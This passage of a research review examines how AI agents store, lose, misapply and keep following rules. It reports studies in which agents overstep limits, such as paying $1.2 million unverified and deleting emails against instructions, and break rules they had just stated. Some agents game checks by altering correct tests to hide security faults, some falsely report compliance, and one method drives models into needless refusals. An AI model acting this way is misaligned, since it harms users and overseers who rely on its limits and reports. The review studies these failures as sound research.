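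An alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only what the agent did and how it turned out. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either shows them to the agent directly or writes temporary advice from them. It picks the approach that has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. It discards any advice after the task.

The researchers tested all nine combinations of three open models and three benchmarks. Average success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning was as follows.

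| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

A more direct comparison kept the method the same and changed only whether the agent stored its advice afterwards. Discarding the advice was better in all four combinations tested. For Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, success was 54.7% when the agent discarded the advice and 26.7% when it stored it. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. These results favour writing lessons for the current task over reusing old ones, but they are not evidence against lessons in general, since Anti-Persistence writes them too.

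The evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of six settings, lessons drawn from records made while a flagged lesson was in use were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve some lessons mainly for hard tasks. Those lessons would be flagged without being wrong, and so would later lessons drawn from the same hard tasks.

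Li and colleagues also compared raw histories with several kinds of processed memory. The table gives average scores over all 20 games.

| What carries over between episodes | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 | 30.5 |
| Full histories | 48.0 | 48.2 | 37.3 |
| A rewritten prompt (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 | 31.8 |
| Self-criticisms (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 | 34.4 |
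| Reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (AWM) | 37.0 | 37.8 | 28.9 |

Full histories have the highest average score across the three models, at 44.5, but EvoTest averages 43.7 and has the highest score with Opus 5. Reflexion has the highest average when each trial is judged by its best score. The advantage of full histories therefore depends on the model and the measure. Full histories still worked when situations changed. With Opus 5, scores in the changing games rose by 2.88 points per episode with full histories and by 2.70 with Reflexion, the best of the other methods.

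One run shows the risk of discarding the evidence. In a game about combining gems, an agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and failed. Its rewritten prompt then forbade fusing any gems at that level or the next, including one combination that would have worked. With the full history, the agent could have seen that it had tried only one combination.

The case for storing lessons is stronger when the new task differs more from the old one. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) moved memories between different kinds of coding task and found that more abstract memories transferred better. In one example, an agent with a raw record copied exact commands from it, which caused errors because they did not suit the new task, while an agent with a general insight succeeded. Raw records did better in the changing games, perhaps because the rule and the available actions stayed the same.

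The quality of the lesson also matters. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next correct or deliberately wrong lessons for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The model succeeded in 40% of tasks with correct lessons, 20% with wrong ones and 23% with none. Thirty tasks are too few to be sure of the differences, but the result suggests that agents do not always ignore a lesson's content. On a shopping benchmark, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when a stronger model vetted each lesson before it was stored.

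Other systems run such checks when they write a lesson. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a model compares four attempts at a task and proposes lessons that include when they apply. The system stores a lesson only if two other models approve it. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs its model to accept a rule only if it remains useful without the names, values and wording of the original case. That test would rightly remove "headphones" and "$140" from the shop's note. But a model might also wrongly remove the $100 limit, leaving a rule to get approval for refunds of any size.

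### Lessons applied too widely

A rule remembered without its limit can cause violations as well as needless avoidance. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite kind of correction from the supervisor's. Their agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it there was no need to ask. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

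In a new session, the agent faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where it should have checked before acting. It had either no memory, a transcript of the earlier chore, or its own note about that chore. After one such chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With this note, it sent about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account in all ten runs, whereas it raised the problem every time without the note.

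The table shows how often agents acted without the necessary check in 100 everyday scenarios, such as cancelling a care visit. The original chores all involved coding.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
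| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues separate two ways an agent can apply an instruction too broadly. A note may cover more situations than the user's instruction did, which is an error in writing, or the agent may act on a memory in situations the memory does not cover, which is an error in reading. Both occurred. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. But transcripts, which add nothing to what the user said, also led to unsafe actions. Even notes rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Checking a note's wording is therefore not enough to establish that an agent will apply it narrowly.

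These notes changed behaviour far more than the lessons that Zhao and colleagues altered, and usually more than the transcripts did. This may be because "do not ask for confirmation" is a direct instruction that applies at an obvious moment, while much of the advice in the other study was vague. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

In a second experiment, agents repaired ten outdated software tests, where the code was right and the test was wrong. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and a security or data safeguard was broken. Sonnet 5 altered the correct test to hide the fault in 82.3% of runs with its own notes, 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory. The transcripts preserved the reason for the earlier repairs, whereas a typical note recorded only that the agent should update the test when it conflicts with the code. However, transcripts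 raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 11.0% to 44.7%.

Complaints about a failure can have a similar effect. In a third experiment, users described being hurt by feedback that had missed their errors. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. It had learned to criticise but not to limit its criticism to real flaws, like an agent that sends every refund to the supervisor.

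All these scenarios fall outside the proper scope of the memory by design, so the percentages do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use or how much the same notes help where they apply. Five of the six models also come from Anthropic. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes. Only 15% of them stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still changed its behaviour in most of the experiments.

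Liang and colleagues suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, and that an agent should ask before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They have not tested either remedy. For the shop, such a note might read, "The supervisor required approval for a $140 headphone refund because it was above $100; the type of goods did not matter." The shop would still have to test whether the agent then refunds the $60 headphones without asking.

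## Breaking a rule that the agent can still state

Suppose the agent's note contains the whole refund rule, and the harness loads the note at the start of the session. A customer asks for $140 back, and the agent pays without the approval the rule requires. To find out why, a researcher can copy the conversation up to just before the payment and ask the model in that copy what the refund rule is. If the model can't state the rule, the rule has dropped out of the prompt or the model can't find it there. If it can, the researcher can ask whether this refund needs approval. The model may get that wrong, or it may answer both questions correctly even though the agent paid without approval.

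Several experiments separate these cases. Most of them give the model a rule at the start and do not correct violations, so they measure how well the model follows the rule rather than how often it repeats a failure.

### Correct answers and non-compliant proposals

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) presents DriftBench, in which seven models plan research studies in conversation, without tools. Each of 38 briefs lists five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size, and a few forbidden moves. The model proposes a study, and over the next four turns the user asks it to make it more novel, strengthen it and add to it. In the sixth turn, the model writes its final proposal.

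After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked a copy of the conversation to reproduce the constraints word for word. The original conversation never included the answer, so the question could not act as a reminder. The brief stayed in the prompt, so this tested whether the model could find and repeat the constraints, not its long-term memory. In all 1,423 runs where no length limit cut off the last answer, the model reproduced at least 80% of the items.

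Kruthof calculated the share of runs under pressure in which the model restated the constraints correctly but did not fully respect at least one of them in its final proposal. This share ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 8% to 99% from 2,146 runs. That range mixed the two judges' scores, so Kruthof now reports them separately, and has also removed 30 stray pilot runs.

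These rates include constraints that a proposal only stretched or handled ambiguously, and these make up 91% of the cases counted under the Opus judge. Even when the user made only one request, the mixed judges found 33% of proposals not fully compliant, compared with 53% under pressure. Human readers of a sample found a clear violation in 2 of 26 proposals written after one request (7.7%) and 15 of 41 written under pressure (36.6%). So pressure does seem to cause violations, but fewer than the headline rates suggest.

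In one run, the brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal. It gave the correct figure of 10,000 in its final restatement, but then wrote 1,000 again in its last proposal and marked the constraint as satisfied.

The models' own checklists were no better at finding such errors. Kruthof examined 229 checklist entries, each covering a constraint that a judge had found stretched or broken. The models declared compliance in 223 of them and reported a problem in none. If the shop's agent had to confirm the refund rule before every payment, it could do so correctly each time and still make unapproved refunds.

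### Warnings about broken constraints

Kruthof also tested feedback, using a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, as a monitor. It checked the proposal after each of the first five turns and, when it found a clear violation, sent a warning that named the constraint. The monitor's warnings named a constraint in 65.3% of cases if the previous warning had named it, and in 50.2% if it had not.

As with repeat rates, selection can produce this pattern even if warnings don't backfire, because the constraints that the monitor names are harder than average. Suppose half the constraints are hard and half are easy, and the monitor flags a hard one at 80% of its checks and an easy one at 20%. If warnings had no effect, it would flag 68% of the named constraints again and 32% of the others. Even if a warning cut the chance of another violation by a quarter, the monitor would flag 51% of the named constraints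 again, still more than the 32% for the others. A monitor that misreads a constraint once may also misread it again.

A fairer test compares runs with and without warnings. Kruthof also ran a version in which the model had to review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The table shows how often the final proposal did not fully comply despite a correct restatement.

| Model | Pressure only | With reminders of the brief | With warnings |
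|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 57.9% |

Warnings clearly helped only Flash-Lite. For the other three models, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the intervals are wide because Kruthof ran each brief only once with warnings. Reminders helped Qwen most. If forgetting had caused the violations, reminders should have removed most of them in every model.

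### Do prohibitions fade?

An agent might also become less likely to follow a rule as a conversation grows. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a scripted debugging job. In the second turn, the model read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every response, and five prohibited something. Sometime between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a full incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

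Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the required incident number. Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions declines over time while models keep performing required actions. The results for individual rules are more mixed. The table gives compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 for two of the four models with per-rule results.

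| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |

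Models followed most prohibitions, but Qwen often failed to add the required audit tag. Gemma 4 followed every rule at every depth in this version of the test. The two prohibitions that Mistral broke most often forbid things that are natural in a long technical report, so how much the task encourages breaking a rule may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition. In DriftBench, models followed prohibitions better than any other type of constraint. Judges found 2.5% of prohibitions stretched or broken, compared with 19.8% of limits on resources, although DriftBench's conversations had only six turns.

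Gamage's main explanation is that the policy competes with a growing amount of later text for the model's attention. Required phrases may survive because each response leaves an example to copy, much as a failed call does, while obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. The study's conference abstract combines the two ideas, but the full paper treats copying as a rival explanation that its design can't rule out. Copying could also explain the fading, since one response with bullet points gives the model an example to copy in the next. Gamage proposes testing this by replacing the model's earlier responses with ones that obey every rule, but has not run the test.

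The study did not measure attention either. In some runs, Gamage added descriptions of 20 tools that the job didn't need, which made violations more common in many of the models. In two models, neutral descriptions of similar length had much less effect, which suggests that the content of the added text matters as well as its length. But there were no results for individual rules in those two models. The study also did not include a rule with real consequences, such as a ban on revealing passwords or paying refunds without approval.

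### Working out that the rule applies now

An agent may know a rule and all the relevant facts but fail to combine them. If the shop's $100 limit applied to each customer's total for the month, the agent would have to add last week's $60 refund to today's $80 to see that it needed approval.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied this kind of failure in a small simulated file system. The agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. It first saw the state of every lock. Later, a background job switched some of the locks and reported which files were affected, but not whether they were now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out whether a file was locked.

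When the models gave commands without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 15.2%. When they wrote out their reasoning before each command, the rates fell to 1.4–2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4–4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. The ranges cover three versions of the test that kept different amounts of earlier reasoning in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, keeping all of it lowered the rate by only half a percentage point compared with keeping none, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped more in episodes twice as long, lowering the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

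Earlier notes could also mislead the agent. In one test, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then the background job locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 of 75 without them. With the notes in the prompt, fresh reasoning reduced the count from 31 to 21, so the model responded to the change more often but still not reliably.

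Keeping track of changes was only part of the difficulty. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files that the history had last described as locked, with no later event switching the lock. In separate tests, the model answered questions about such unchanged locks almost perfectly. Giving it a correct table of all the locks just before the command cut its violation rate from 49% to 32% of attempts, while its own reasoning cut the rate to 6%. Meaningless filler of the same length as the reasoning made no clear difference. The reasoning therefore seems to help the model apply what it knows to its next action.

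Bad reasoning can also cause a violation. Mouseli and Moayedi took histories in which a file was locked and inserted reasoning that the model had written for a version in which the file was unlocked. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning for the correct history. Both models are small and come from the same developer. Larger models may need less written reasoning for a task this simple.

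### Rules that agents read and then broke

An agent can also work out that a rule applies and still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a workplace rule. The right response was to do what the rule allowed, then stop and report. The harness included an instruction to keep going until the task was finished, and it made agents resume if they stopped early.

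When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it used any work tools. Lee and colleagues had a language model read a sample of the transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations (89%), the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted. Across the whole sample, which included rules stated by the user, the agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal (83% of cases). The sample contained only tasks where the agent had followed the rule when nobody pressed it to finish, so these percentages may not apply to other violations.

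When the user stated the same rule in the request, the violation rate was only 8.5%. A supervisor's correction may therefore carry less weight in later sessions, if the agent reads it in a file instead of receiving it as an instruction. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues did not test corrections.

### Rules lost in a summary

The rule can also drop out of the prompt during a long session. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, many harnesses have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary. If the summary omits the refund rule, the agent may no longer be able to state it.

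*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested frontier models on tasks long enough to need several summaries of the conversation. In one set of tasks, the model had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two were missing by the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of what it is building from its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation.

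*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a rule, then other work, and then a request that would break the rule. One of the study's nine rules prohibited purchases above $100.

| What the model could see | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation | 30% |

Stating the rule lowered the violation rate by 47 percentage points, but by only 17 points after the summary. For the purchase limit, the violation rate rose by 43 points after the summary. The summary's effect was much larger for rules specific to one organisation (50 points) than for general safety norms (6 points), because a model may follow the norms from training even when the summary omits them.

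The loss of the rule explains these violations better than the length of the conversation does. With one model, GLM-5.1, Chen found violations in 60% of cases when the rule was removed from a summary and in none when it was restored to the same summary. Similarly, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authority in 87% of cases when a summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them.

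The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. The rule's place in the prompt also matters. In a test of three models, summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not summarise. When the rule came in a user message, as the supervisor's correction does, summarising raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

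Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, has the harness copy the rule back into the prompt word for word after every summary. This returned violations to 0% in the main test. The agents also completed 99% of similar actions that the rule allowed, so pinning caused little needless avoidance. Pinning still relies on the model to obey the rule, unlike code that blocks the payment.

Restoring the rule did not work as well in an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which followed a reported case of an agent deleting someone's email. The user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them after the summary and a message telling it to continue. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted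 emails in 28 of those (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message, so they give less information than 100 independent trials.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Besides removing the rule, the summary may have changed the agent's understanding of the task. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

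## When the agent is told that a rule has changed

Suppose the shop's agent has a note reading "get approval for refunds above $100" and follows it reliably. Then the supervisor announces a new policy. Whether the agent would still be right to follow the old note depends on how the rule has changed.

### Four kinds of change

A shop can tighten a rule, loosen it, withdraw it or add another.

| Change | Old note ("approval above $100") | Refund that exposes the error | Error to count |
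|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened to $50 | Right above $100, but misses $50 to $100 | $80 | Violation |
| Loosened to $200 | Right above $200, wrong from $100 to $200 | $140 | Needless avoidance |
| Withdrawn | Wrong for every refund above $100 | $140 or $300 | Needless avoidance |
| New rule added: photograph the goods | Still right, but incomplete | Any refund | Violation of the new rule, or of the old one |

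Counting only violations would miss an agent that keeps following the old rule after it has been loosened or withdrawn. A single announcement can combine several changes. If the old limit was $100, "From Monday the limit is $200, or $50 for electronics" loosens the rule for coats and tightens it for headphones.

To act on an announcement, the agent has to find the old note and any copies in other files. It then has to replace the note, or limit it if the old rule still covers some cases, such as orders placed before Monday. It also has to leave unrelated rules alone and handle the next refund correctly.

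That last step can fail because the announcement hasn't reached the agent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities in a regulated financial system. The compliance team had dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent couldn't retrieve the new document until a person approved it. Until then, the agent kept imposing the check on those applicants.

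### Adapting without a trial run

*RECAP* (Deshpande, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models keep up with announced changes to constraints. The models wrote texts such as cover letters, and the constraints included word limits, required keywords and a formal tone. Programs checked eight of the 21 types of constraint, and a language model judged the other 13.

At each step, the researchers added, edited or deleted a constraint. Two schedules each had 20 steps, with 11 additions, five edits and four deletions. One mixed the three kinds of change, and the other grouped them by kind. A third schedule had 15 steps and used only constraints that a program could check.

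The system received the text of each rule change and adapted its prompt before being tested. It could practise on requests it made up, but it never saw the test requests in advance and was never told how it did on them. Deshpande and colleagues chose this design because a deployed system has to comply with a change from the next interaction, before anyone can give it feedback.

Let r(t, k) be the share of responses that satisfy constraint type t at step k. The paper defines forgetting as the drop from the best earlier result, with negative values set to zero:

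forgetting(t, k) = max r(t, j) over all earlier steps j − r(t, k)

Its measure of regression, collateral damage, is the average drop from one step to the next among constraint types that the change did not target. Its measure of forward transfer is the share of responses that satisfy a constraint when it first appears. Forward transfer usually means that earlier learning helps with something new, so this share needs to be compared with the same share for a model that has not adapted.

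The researchers also kept checking responses against edited and deleted constraints that the model no longer saw. For deletions, they calculated

unlearning fidelity = 1 − |r(after) − r(default)| / |r(before) − r(default)|

where r(default) is how often responses satisfy the constraint when nobody asks for it. Suppose 90% of responses contained a required keyword, 30% still contain it after the deletion, and 10% would have contained it anyway. The score is then 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. Like a good measure of needless avoidance, this one allows for what the model would do without the old rule.

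The baseline listed all current constraints in each request. The other five methods added their own material to the prompt. The table gives average results for two of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Method | What it adds | Constraints satisfied, Llama | Constraints satisfied, GPT-OSS | Forgetting, GPT-OSS (points) | Satisfied when new, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 59.5% | 63.0% | 17.9 | 68.3% |
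| ICL | Sample responses | 59.2% | 59.8% | 21.1 | 68.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | A growing sheet of advice | 60.0% | 61.0% | 22.4 | 62.4% |
| ACE | A playbook written after practice | 60.2% | 45.4% | 33.0 | 63.9% |
| GEPA | A prompt evolved by trial and selection | 60.3% | 50.6% | 26.8 | 66.3% |
| MIPROv2 | The best of several proposed prompts | 59.5% | 57.1% | 22.2 | 62.9% |

Deshpande and colleagues found that no method significantly improved on the baseline for any model. ACE did worst on GPT-OSS-120B. Its playbook grew from 187 to about 9,000 characters, and the model began to refuse requests because old advice appeared to contradict current constraints. With five times as much practice, ACE satisfied only 34.0% of constraints and the model refused 47.8% of requests. Showing ACE every current constraint while it adapted raised the share of constraints satisfied to 61.4%, still slightly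 below the baseline, which used about a third as many tokens.

MIPROv2 had a similar problem on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. It wrote an early topic and opening phrase into its prompt and never revised them, and 31% of responses followed outdated instructions even though the request contained the correct rule.

The baseline shows 17.9 points of forgetting, even though it stores nothing between steps and so has nothing to forget. Those points must come from other causes, such as competition among a larger number of constraints or chance variation around an earlier peak. Only forgetting above 17.9 points can therefore count against a method.

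On GPT-OSS-20B, ICL satisfied 75.4% of new constraints at the first opportunity after each was added, compared with 62.5% for the baseline, but its average over all steps was slightly lower (53.9% compared with 55.5%). Testing only the first opportunity would therefore have favoured ICL, although the baseline's result varied widely between schedules.

RECAP tests written responses, not actions, and it does not measure repeated violations because the models are never told that they have broken a constraint. *PolicyBank* (2026) is closer to the refund desk because it adapts τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. After a task that exposes a gap in the written policy, such as a missing exception to a ban, the agent gets a simpler version, a different instance and a more complex variant of the same task.

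### Withdrawn rules that still affect behaviour

Language models sometimes keep following a rule after the user has clearly withdrawn it. Zhu (2026) tested this in *Dead text or binding clause?* using conversations where a user asked for several extra helper functions in a program, then withdrew one of the requests. The model wrote code only at the end, so it had no earlier code of its own to copy.

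When other messages came between the request and its withdrawal, Qwen3-8B included the unwanted function in 1.1% of programs with two such requests, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included it in about 600 programs each.

Zhu also tried several ways of making the withdrawal clearer to Qwen3-8B, this time including conversations where the withdrawal came immediately.

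| What the model saw | Programs with the withdrawn function |
|---|---|
| The original conversation | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant sentence | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a sentence recording the withdrawal | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a sentence saying what to do instead | 4.7% |
| A single list of the current requirements | 0% |

With the single list, a program could not read the resulting code in 6.0% of cases, compared with 0.2% with the original conversation. The overall task score also fell slightly.

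Naming the old rule can also make a model follow it more often. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B formatting rules that changed over four to eight turns. The model followed withdrawn rules in 13.0% of scored cases without any list, and in 14.8% with a list of current rules. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the rate rose to 38.0%. Unlike in Zhu's study, a list of current rules alone did not help, though the models and tasks differed.

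Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to write out which rules were current and which the user had withdrawn. With familiar types of rule, it did this perfectly in 92% of turns, yet it followed withdrawn rules in 25.8% of cases, up from 11.0% before training. Further training on pairs of responses, where the rejected response usually followed a withdrawn rule, lowered that rate to 4.2%. However, the resulting model was worse than the original at following general instructions, scoring 66.0% on a standard test, down from 72.5%.

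These results suggest that if a shop's agent runs on a small model, rewriting the note as "get approval for refunds above $200" works better than adding "ignore the $100 limit".

### Keeping a history of changes

Replacing the note loses information that may still matter, since the shop may return to the old limit or still apply it to earlier orders. As Ding and colleagues point out, an agent can mark a rule as superseded only if its memory holds both versions, with their dates and the authority behind each. Many plain-text memories do not hold all of this information.

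Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, tested a memory that keeps such a history. Their benchmark contains chains of related tasks in three domains:

- Command-line work, with 441 tasks in 89 chains. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page, but the method of deployment, the file location, the permissions and the branch policy change from version to version.
- Software development, with 493 steps in 50 chains drawn from the histories of real projects.
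- User preferences, with 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated users. One user likes hard hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and later prefers gentle walks.

The command-line and software tasks state the new requirements, while the agent has to infer many of the preference changes from conversations.

The proposed memory, EvoMem, adds a record whenever the agent revises or overwrites stored information. The record contains the old and new text, the time, the reason and the evidence. For the refund rule, it might show that the limit rose from $100 to $200 on Monday and include the supervisor's message as evidence. When the agent starts a task, it retrieves its latest memory and any relevant records of change.

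Across eight models, average accuracy was 39.6% without EvoMem and 1.5 points higher with it. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and domain.

| Domain | Accuracy without EvoMem | Gain (points) | Chain accuracy without EvoMem | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43.6% | 2.4 | 21.5% | 6.1 |
| Software | 27.9% | 0.4 | 10.0% | 2.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3% | 1.7 | 40.0% | 3.2 |

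For command-line work and preferences, chain accuracy is the share of chains in which the agent gets everything right. For software, it is the share of a chain completed before the first failure. Chain accuracy would be low even if nothing changed, though Xu and colleagues treat the low figure as evidence that agents struggle with change. An agent with a 43.6% chance of solving each of five independent tasks would solve all five 1.6% of the time. The observed chain accuracy of 21.5% is much higher, probably because some chains are easier than others.

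The accuracy figures also do not show how often an agent repeated outdated behaviour. A command-line task might fail because the agent saved a file in the old location, or because its program never worked. The ordinary command-line agent has no lasting memory and sees each version in a separate session, so it cannot carry outdated behaviour over from an earlier one. Its 43.6% accuracy therefore mainly reflects how hard the tasks are. The 2.4-point gain may come from having any memory at all rather than from having a history of changes.

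Researchers could also run the previous version's tests on each failed attempt, much as Deshpande and colleagues kept checking deleted constraints. If an attempt passes the old tests but fails the new ones, the agent probably followed the old rule. An agent that had seen only the new version would again be the baseline.

Xu and colleagues do report a more specific measure for three models on the software tasks, which is how often the agents' changes broke something that had previously worked. This happened in 9.1% of cases without EvoMem and 6.3% with it. The measure is relevant to whether an agent keeps unrelated rules intact, but not to whether it abandons the old rule.

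### Rules that emerge when a plan breaks them

Sometimes an agent learns of a rule only by breaking it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on planning 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. If a plan for removing wrinkles from a suit uses an iron, the model may learn that there is no iron in the house, or that the user worries about tools that generate high heat. It then has to revise the plan without breaking any constraint it already knows.

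The benchmark counts repeated violations. After a constraint had been revealed, models still broke it an average of 0.30 times per task if it concerned the household and 0.50 times if it concerned the user's preferences. About 18% of tasks ended early because two plans in a row revealed nothing new, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model was stuck repeating violations.

These are counts per task, so a model that discovers more constraints has more chances to repeat a violation. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the repeated-violation rate, assuming that the model discovers constraints at a steady pace and that every later plan could violate any constraint already discovered.

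| Model | Repeats per task | Estimated opportunities per task | Estimated repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.39 | 72 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.36 | 62 | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.12 | 25 | 5% |

DeepSeek repeats more violations per task than Qwen but fewer per opportunity. The true rates are uncertain because many plans would never involve a given constraint. The results also lack a baseline for how often the same models would break these constraints at the same point without being told.

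Forgetting seems to explain only part of the difficulty. When the researchers listed every revealed constraint at each turn, the share of tasks ending with a plan that met all the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15%. Full success, which also requires the plan to be safe and workable, rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested.

Other feedback made models break constraints they had been respecting. After models received criticism of a plan's quality, full success rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two commercial ones. Similarly, a shop's agent might stop asking for approval after being told to write friendlier refund messages.

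### One revised rule or a pile of notes

Over several months, the agent may collect notes such as "3 March: needed approval for $140" and "9 April: limit now $200". It can keep each correction as a separate note or revise a single rule.

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with lasting memory, tested how agents revise their memory in its private benchmark, Context-Bench V2. In one example, an agent's memory already held three dated corrections about office orders when a user complained again. Claude Fable 5 wrote a general rule, while GPT-5.6-Luna added a fourth dated correction. In another example, a rule was scattered across three places. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, removed the outdated versions, while weaker ones left contradictory text.

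This is a vendor's test. Outsiders cannot inspect its tasks, and a language model acts as the judge. The examples show how models edit memory, but not whether the general rule reduced later violations. A general rule can also be too broad, as Liang and colleagues found with notes about asking for confirmation.

The wording of a stored correction may matter too. It can describe what happened ("the supervisor objected to an unapproved refund") or give a command ("RULE: get approval before paying refunds above $200"). In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) present a system that turns corrections into commands, replaces superseded ones and shows each command when it becomes relevant. They tested it in 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support, where the corrections concerned one company and the test another.

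With the new system, the agent met 95% of the scoring criteria on average, compared with 55% when it retrieved pieces of past conversations and 10% with no memory. In the nine scenarios about rules that changed, including rules that were replaced, deleted or reinstated, the figures were 97%, 81% and 7%. Retrieval therefore worked fairly well for changed rules, and the new system's advantage over retrieval was smaller there than overall.

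The results do not show that commands work better than descriptions, because Vahdat and Vaezipoor did not test the wording separately. The full system also learned from failed tool calls, resolved conflicts and chose when to show each rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor created both the system and the benchmark. A fair comparison would give agents the same current rule at the same moment, once as a description and once as a command.

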